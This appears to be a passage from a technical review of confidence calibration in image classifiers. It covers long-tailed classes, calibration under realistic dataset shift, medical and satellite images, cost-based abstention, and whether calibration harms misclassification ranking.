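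Calibration errors on rare classes also have little effect on overall ECE. Aimar's accuracies imply that about 14% of ImageNet-LT's classes have fewer than 20 training images. Even on the balanced test set, an ECE of 20 points on images of those classes adds at most 2.8 points to the total, and on a long-tailed test set it would add almost nothing.

Li and Zhang give separate errors for head, middle and tail classes. The table does not name its dataset, but the accompanying AUCs match their results for CIFAR-100-LT. ECE in points was:

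| Score | All | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 19.4 | 11.5 | 18.3 | 36.8 |
| RF-DLC | 10.9 | 6.4 | 11.1 | 16.7 |

Without correction, calibration error is three times as large on tail classes as on head classes, a difference readers cannot infer from the overall error of 19.4. RF-DLC more than halves the tail error, but what remains is still larger than the overall error of many uncorrected networks trained on classes of equal size.

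These groups are presumably defined by the true class. Grouping by the predicted class instead can reverse the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Under the frequency mechanism, the network often confidently mistakes images of rare classes for common ones, so it looks overconfident on those images. But when it predicts a rare class, it tends to be underconfident. Anyone reporting a tail result therefore needs to state which grouping they used.

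Grouping by true class can also make a perfectly calibrated network look miscalibrated. Suppose 60% of a set of blurred images show cats and 40% show foxes, and the network labels them all as cats with a confidence of 0.60. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but it is 40 points underconfident on the cats and 60 points overconfident on the foxes. Grouping by true class shows which classes have large gaps between confidence and accuracy, but grouping by predicted class is closer to what a user needs, because the user sees only the prediction.

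The class groups need checking. For ordinary training on ImageNet-LT, Li and Zhang report accuracies of 53.5% on the head third of the classes and 44.0% on the tail third. Aimar's network had almost the same overall accuracy but got 66.5% on classes with many images and 15.9% on those with few. Different cut-offs cannot explain the discrepancy, because the third of classes with the most images lies entirely within Aimar's many-image group. If that third averaged 53.5%, the rest of the group would need an accuracy above 100%.

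A likely explanation is that Li and Zhang split the classes by index. In CIFAR-100-LT, the classes are indexed in order of size, so this separates large classes from small ones. ImageNet-LT keeps ImageNet's order, which starts with about 400 animal classes, so the supposed head would be mostly animals and the supposed tail mostly objects. This would also explain why their networks mistook ImageNet-LT tail images for head classes in only 4% of cases for the last quarter of the classes, compared with 46% on CIFAR-100-LT.

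Measured calibration error also has a higher noise floor in small groups. With 15 bins and evenly spread confidences, a perfectly calibrated network would average an error of about 0.9 points on ImageNet-LT's many-image classes, 0.8 on the medium group and 1.5 on the few-image group. Grouping by predicted class raises the few-image figure further, because networks trained on unequal classes seldom predict the rare ones. A report should therefore give each group's number of images, mean confidence and accuracy, so that readers can see the direction of the error and how much of it could be due to chance.

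## Checking whether a good result carries over to other data and to decisions

Few users have images that match ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-LT. For example, a hospital may replace its scanner, or a wildlife survey may photograph species that were missing from the training data. A low ECE on the three sets shows that a method can work, but researchers have found that different networks and calibrators work best on other data. A low ECE doesn't guarantee good decisions either, because those also depend on accuracy, the consequences of errors and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

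### Eight datasets with realistic shifts

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues ran the broadest check in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on ordinary and shifted images.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | What changes under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs of living things | 17 | Subtypes within each class |
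| Entity30 | Photographs of many kinds of things | 30 | Subtypes within each class |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| CXR | Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, disease frequency |
| RETINA | Photographs of the retina | 5 | Equipment, country, disease frequency |
| EMBED | Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| iCam | Wildlife photographs | 182 | Location, class frequency |
| DomainNet | Photographs, then drawings, paintings and clip art | 345 | Style, class frequency |

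Four of these shifts change both the class frequencies and the look of the images, while each of the three ImageNet sets changes only one. Changing both makes the tests more realistic, but it also makes it harder to tell why a method fails.

For each dataset, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, using five training losses. That comes to exactly 420 networks, so they trained each combination once. The evidence therefore comes from patterns that repeat across datasets rather than from any single comparison.

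### Lowering confidence during training

Before any post-hoc calibration, the best loss under shift combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probabilities out. With smoothed targets $t_k$, the loss for an image is

$$-\sum_k t_k \log p_k + \alpha \sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad \alpha = 0.1.$$

Among the networks trained from scratch, this combination had the lowest ECE on shifted images for seven of the eight datasets. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither technique alone did as well consistently.

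A calculation suggests why both entropy regularisation and label smoothing are needed. For an image whose label is certain, with 17 possible classes, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.999 with entropy regularisation alone, 0.953 with label smoothing alone (at the study's strength of 0.05), and 0.912 with both. Entropy regularisation has little effect when the target is 1, but it roughly doubles the effect of smoothing.

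The combination lowers confidence on every image, shifted or not. It probably works by making the network underconfident on clean images, which offsets some of its overconfidence on shifted ones, as in the newer networks tested on ImageNet-C. Consistent with this, Roschewitz and colleagues found that it often worsened calibration on clean images. After they applied a post-hoc calibrator, no training loss was consistently better than the standard one.

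### Showing the calibrator unrelated images

For single networks, the most effective post-hoc method was to add unrelated images to the data used to fit the calibrator. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one close-up photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary images. They gave each texture image a target probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ classes, then fitted the calibrator as usual.

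For a network with logits of 4, 2 and 1, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the loss on a texture image by 0.54. On ordinary images alone, the higher temperature fits better once the network gets about 29% of them wrong. Adding one texture image for every ten ordinary ones lowers that threshold to about 24%. The textures thus raise the fitted temperature, which makes the network less confident on every later image.

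Temperature scaling fitted this way did at least as well under shift as energy-based scaling, which sets a temperature for each image. When all the calibrators were fitted with textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant. Much of the advantage that Kim and Kwon reported for energy-based scaling may therefore come from the unrelated images it uses. Density-aware calibration, another method designed for shift, helped on the mammograms, made little difference on several datasets and worsened some results on the tissue slides.

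The textures helped even on medical images, which look nothing like them. This makes sense if the textures mainly lower confidence, which would also explain why, on several datasets, the same calibrators had a higher ECE on ordinary images. Someone who expects mostly ordinary images may do better with a calibrator fitted without textures.

### Foundation models and ensembles

Networks fine-tuned from foundation models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted images and with every calibrator. Size doesn't explain the advantage, because larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated, and a ViT-B fine-tuned from the foundation model DINOv2 was better calibrated than a ViT-B trained from scratch.

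Ensembles of three networks improved calibration further. Calibrating the finished ensemble worked less well under shift than calibrating each member, but it often gave a lower ECE on ordinary images. Using textures often worsened the calibration of ensembles on both shifted and ordinary images. Averaging already lowers confidence, so lowering it further with textures probably makes the ensembles underconfident.

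Roschewitz and colleagues recommend using a foundation model for both single networks and ensembles. For a single network, they recommend including textures in the data used to fit the calibrator, and for an ensemble, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member. This advice suits networks that become overconfident under shift. A network that stays underconfident, as ConvNeXt did on ImageNet-C, would need its confidence raised.

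### Medical images

Results on ImageNet can also mislead about which architecture to choose. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet-trained networks on each of four medical datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, ViT and BEiT, on all four. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt's raw ECE had been more than twice ViT's. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit medical images because they pick up local patterns such as edges and textures, but they did not test this explanation. The fine-tuning may also have removed the underconfidence that ConvNeXt had on ImageNet.

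The breast result is weak evidence by itself. If a fifth of the 780 images were used for testing, a perfectly calibrated network with evenly spread confidences would still have a measured ECE of about 10 points with 15 bins, from sampling noise alone. The agreement across all four datasets is more convincing.

Splines and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on clean ImageNet photographs, but temperature scaling and its ensemble version were the most reliable on the medical data. A likely reason is that small fitting sets have too few images to fit a flexible curve.

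Hekler and colleagues also corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, including black corners and stray characters. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt had the lowest ECE overall. Both errors grew with the corruption, unlike on ImageNet-C, so Hekler and colleagues conclude that the earlier robustness came from training on large amounts of similar data, not from the architecture.

### New subtypes of familiar classes

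A shift can also change which subtypes of a category appear, while image quality and style stay the same. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as dog or fungus, from some of their subtypes and tested them on others. Their largest dataset, ImageNet-25, has 25 categories, with 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 new ones in testing. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50, with the temperature fitted on familiar subtypes. Each pair gives the figure for familiar subtypes first, then the figure for new ones.

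| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Raw ECE on new subtypes | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0, 60.7 | 93.4, 82.3 | 21.7 | 17.8 |
| Living-17 | 89.2, 56.8 | 93.4, 84.4 | 27.6 | 19.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0, 45.3 | 88.1, 71.8 | 26.5 | 18.7 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2, 63.6 | 86.6, 82.9 | 19.3 | 8.3 |

On ImageNet-25, accuracy fell by 30 points between familiar and new subtypes, while confidence fell by 11. Temperature scaling removed 3.9 of the 21.7 points of calibration error. It helped most on iNaturalist, where the network was already about 10 points overconfident on familiar species. A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes corrects roughly the calibration error on those subtypes, but leaves the additional error on new ones.

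Su and colleagues also compared this shift with the ImageNet-C corruptions. They corrupted images of familiar subtypes until accuracy fell as much as it had on new subtypes. On ImageNet-25, mean confidence fell by 18.6 points on the corrupted images and by 10.8 points on the new subtypes. At the same loss of accuracy, a test on corrupted images would therefore understate the overconfidence on new subtypes by about 8 points.

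Recognising that a subtype is new is also hard. Su and colleagues tested several scores for how unusual an image is, measuring the chance that a score was higher for a random image of a new subtype than for one of a familiar subtype. Guessing would give 50%. On ImageNet-25, low confidence reached 72%, energy 71% and distance from the training features only 45%, so calibrators that rely on distance, such as TrustMix, would probably do little for such a network. Training the network on ordinary ImageNet first raised the result for distance to 75% and narrowed the gap in ECE between new and familiar subtypes from 19.2 points to 12.8.

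Training on more varied data seems to help calibration on new subtypes. The network stayed well calibrated on new kinds of dog after training on 117 kinds, but it was very overconfident in categories with few training subtypes. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four, keeping the number of images per category fixed, the gap in ECE shrank from 31 points to 23.

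### Satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested whether the network that is best calibrated on clean satellite images is also best calibrated under shift. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 fixed encoders (networks that turn an image into features). They then ranked the encoders by ECE, averaged over four datasets, on clean and corrupted images.

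At cloud severity 3, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.07, which is close to chance. Of the 120 pairs of encoders, about 64 were in the same order in both rankings and 56 in the opposite order. Noise may partly explain the weak correlation. The clean ECEs averaged between 3 and 4 points, and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images. A perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE of around 3 points on a set that small, so much of the clean ranking may be due to chance.

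The rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.72, meaning that about 86% of pairs were in the same order in both. A test on moderately shifted images can therefore be a good guide to results under a stronger shift of the same kind.

Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were no better calibrated on clean data than general encoders, and they had a higher ECE at every severity of every corruption. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images didn't help. At cloud severity 3, it raised the average ECE from 40.0 to 40.3 points for the satellite encoders and from 24.1 to 25.1 for the general ones. Ensembles helped only partly, probably because all five members used the same fixed features and tended to make the same mistakes.

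Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about its fit, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. This is the same trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found, although the corruptions here were artificial.

A user can run a first check on a few hundred labelled images from the new setting. An accuracy of 80% measured on 400 images has a margin of error of about 4 points. That sample is too small to measure ECE precisely, but large enough to detect overconfidence of 20 or 40 points.

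### When to abstain

A common use of confidence is to decide when to pass an image to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10 and a referral costs 2. At a calibrated confidence of $c$, answering costs $10(1-c)$ on average, so referral is cheaper when $c$ is below 0.80. In general, the threshold is

$$1 - \frac{\text{cost of a referral}}{\text{cost of an error}}.$$

Two invented networks classify the same 1,000 images. Network A gives 800 images a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 96% of them. It gives the other 200 a confidence of 0.85 and is right on 70%. Network B is perfectly calibrated, with 600 images at a confidence of 0.95 and 400 at 0.65. The last two columns give the total cost when a referral costs 2.

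| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 90.8 | 5.4 | 920 | 3,600 |
| A, recalibrated | 90.8 | 0 | 720 | 2,000 |
| B | 83.0 | 0 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

When the penalty for an error is 10, network A has a lower total penalty than B despite its overconfidence, and recalibration lowers it by another 200. When the penalty for an error is 100, the confidence threshold for answering rises to 0.98. Network A still answers 800 images because its confidence in them is 99%, and its 32 mistakes give it a much higher total penalty than B, which refers every image.

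Minderer and colleagues compared two real networks from the BiT family. The larger one had an error rate 8 points lower but an ECE 0.9 points higher. It had a lower total cost at every cost ratio they tested, when the networks abstained on at most about 70% of images. They found the same in the other families they studied. They advise choosing the most accurate network in this situation, but warn that real costs may be more complex.

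Their comparison favours accuracy in one respect, because it fixes the share of images on which each network abstains, so only the order of the confidences affects the cost. In the example, if network A always refers its least confident 20% of images and an error costs 10, the total cost is 720 with or without recalibration. Calibration matters more when the user computes a threshold from the costs, as in the table. The two BiT networks also differed much more in accuracy than in ECE.

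### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Referring the least confident images works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The AUC measures this as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. The crude calibrator that gives every image the same confidence can have an ECE near zero, but its AUC is 50%, no better than guessing.

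A calibrator that applies the same strictly increasing function to every confidence preserves the ranking of images by confidence. Temperature scaling always preserves this ranking with two classes but can change it with three or more. For example, an image with logits of 3, 1 and 1 has a confidence of 0.79, and one with logits of 3, 1.8 and −10 has a confidence of 0.77. At a temperature of 2, their confidences become 0.58 and 0.65, which reverses their order.

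Shift can worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence as well as their calibration. Su and colleagues found AUC fell on new subtypes, by 15 to 18 points on most of their datasets and by 5 points on iNaturalist. Fitting a better curve from confidence to accuracy could not reverse that drop.

Lehmann and colleagues found that abstaining on the least confident 10% of satellite images stopped improving accuracy as corruption grew. This is partly because accuracy was already so low. Under the heaviest cloud it averaged 15%, and even if every image removed had been a wrong answer, it would have risen to only 16.7%. They also compared each encoder's errors with the fewest possible at its accuracy, averaged over all abstention rates. The excess rose from 3.8 points on clean images to 18.7 at cloud severity 3, so confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

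### Whether calibration harms the ranking

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs*, argue that standard calibration impairs this ranking in image-text models such as CLIP. They start from the precision of accepted answers, which is the share of answers above a confidence threshold that are correct. In a perfectly calibrated model, this precision equals the average confidence of the accepted answers, so it is below 100% unless every accepted answer has a confidence of 1.

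One alternative to perfect calibration is a target in which accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as confidence rises. At one setting of the curve, answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right 96% of the time and those with a confidence of 0.20 are right 4% of the time. For confidence thresholds above 0.5, this target provably gives accepted answers a precision at least as high as perfect calibration does. For thresholds below 0.5, rejected answers are at least as likely to be wrong as they are under perfect calibration.

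The proof assumes that both models have the same distribution of confidences. If every confidence is 0.80, the calibrated model is right 80% of the time and the S-shaped one 96%, so the proof compares a weaker model with a stronger one. A post-hoc calibrator that leaves the predicted classes unchanged cannot raise accuracy. Relabeling each 0.80 as 0.96 and each 0.20 as 0.04 would also make the S-shaped model perfectly calibrated without changing its ranking. The theorem therefore shows that calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking, but not that calibrating a model makes its ranking worse.

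The experiments show little harm to AUC. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP on six datasets, including textures, flowers, satellite images and handwritten digits. Feature clipping, the calibrator in their main comparison, raised the AUC on four datasets and lowered it on two, by at most 1.3 points. In a separate test on classes absent from the fitting data, another calibration method, DOR, lowered the AUC on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. DOR also involves prompt tuning, which could have caused the drop.

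One method trains a small network to choose a temperature for each image, with a loss that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. With 16 labelled images per class, the gain in AUC ranged from 0.5 points on birds to 13.8 points on satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset. On classes absent from the fitting data, the gain was at most 1 point. Someone who needs to catch errors may therefore benefit from fitting temperatures specifically to separate right answers from wrong ones, but mainly on classes for which they have labels.
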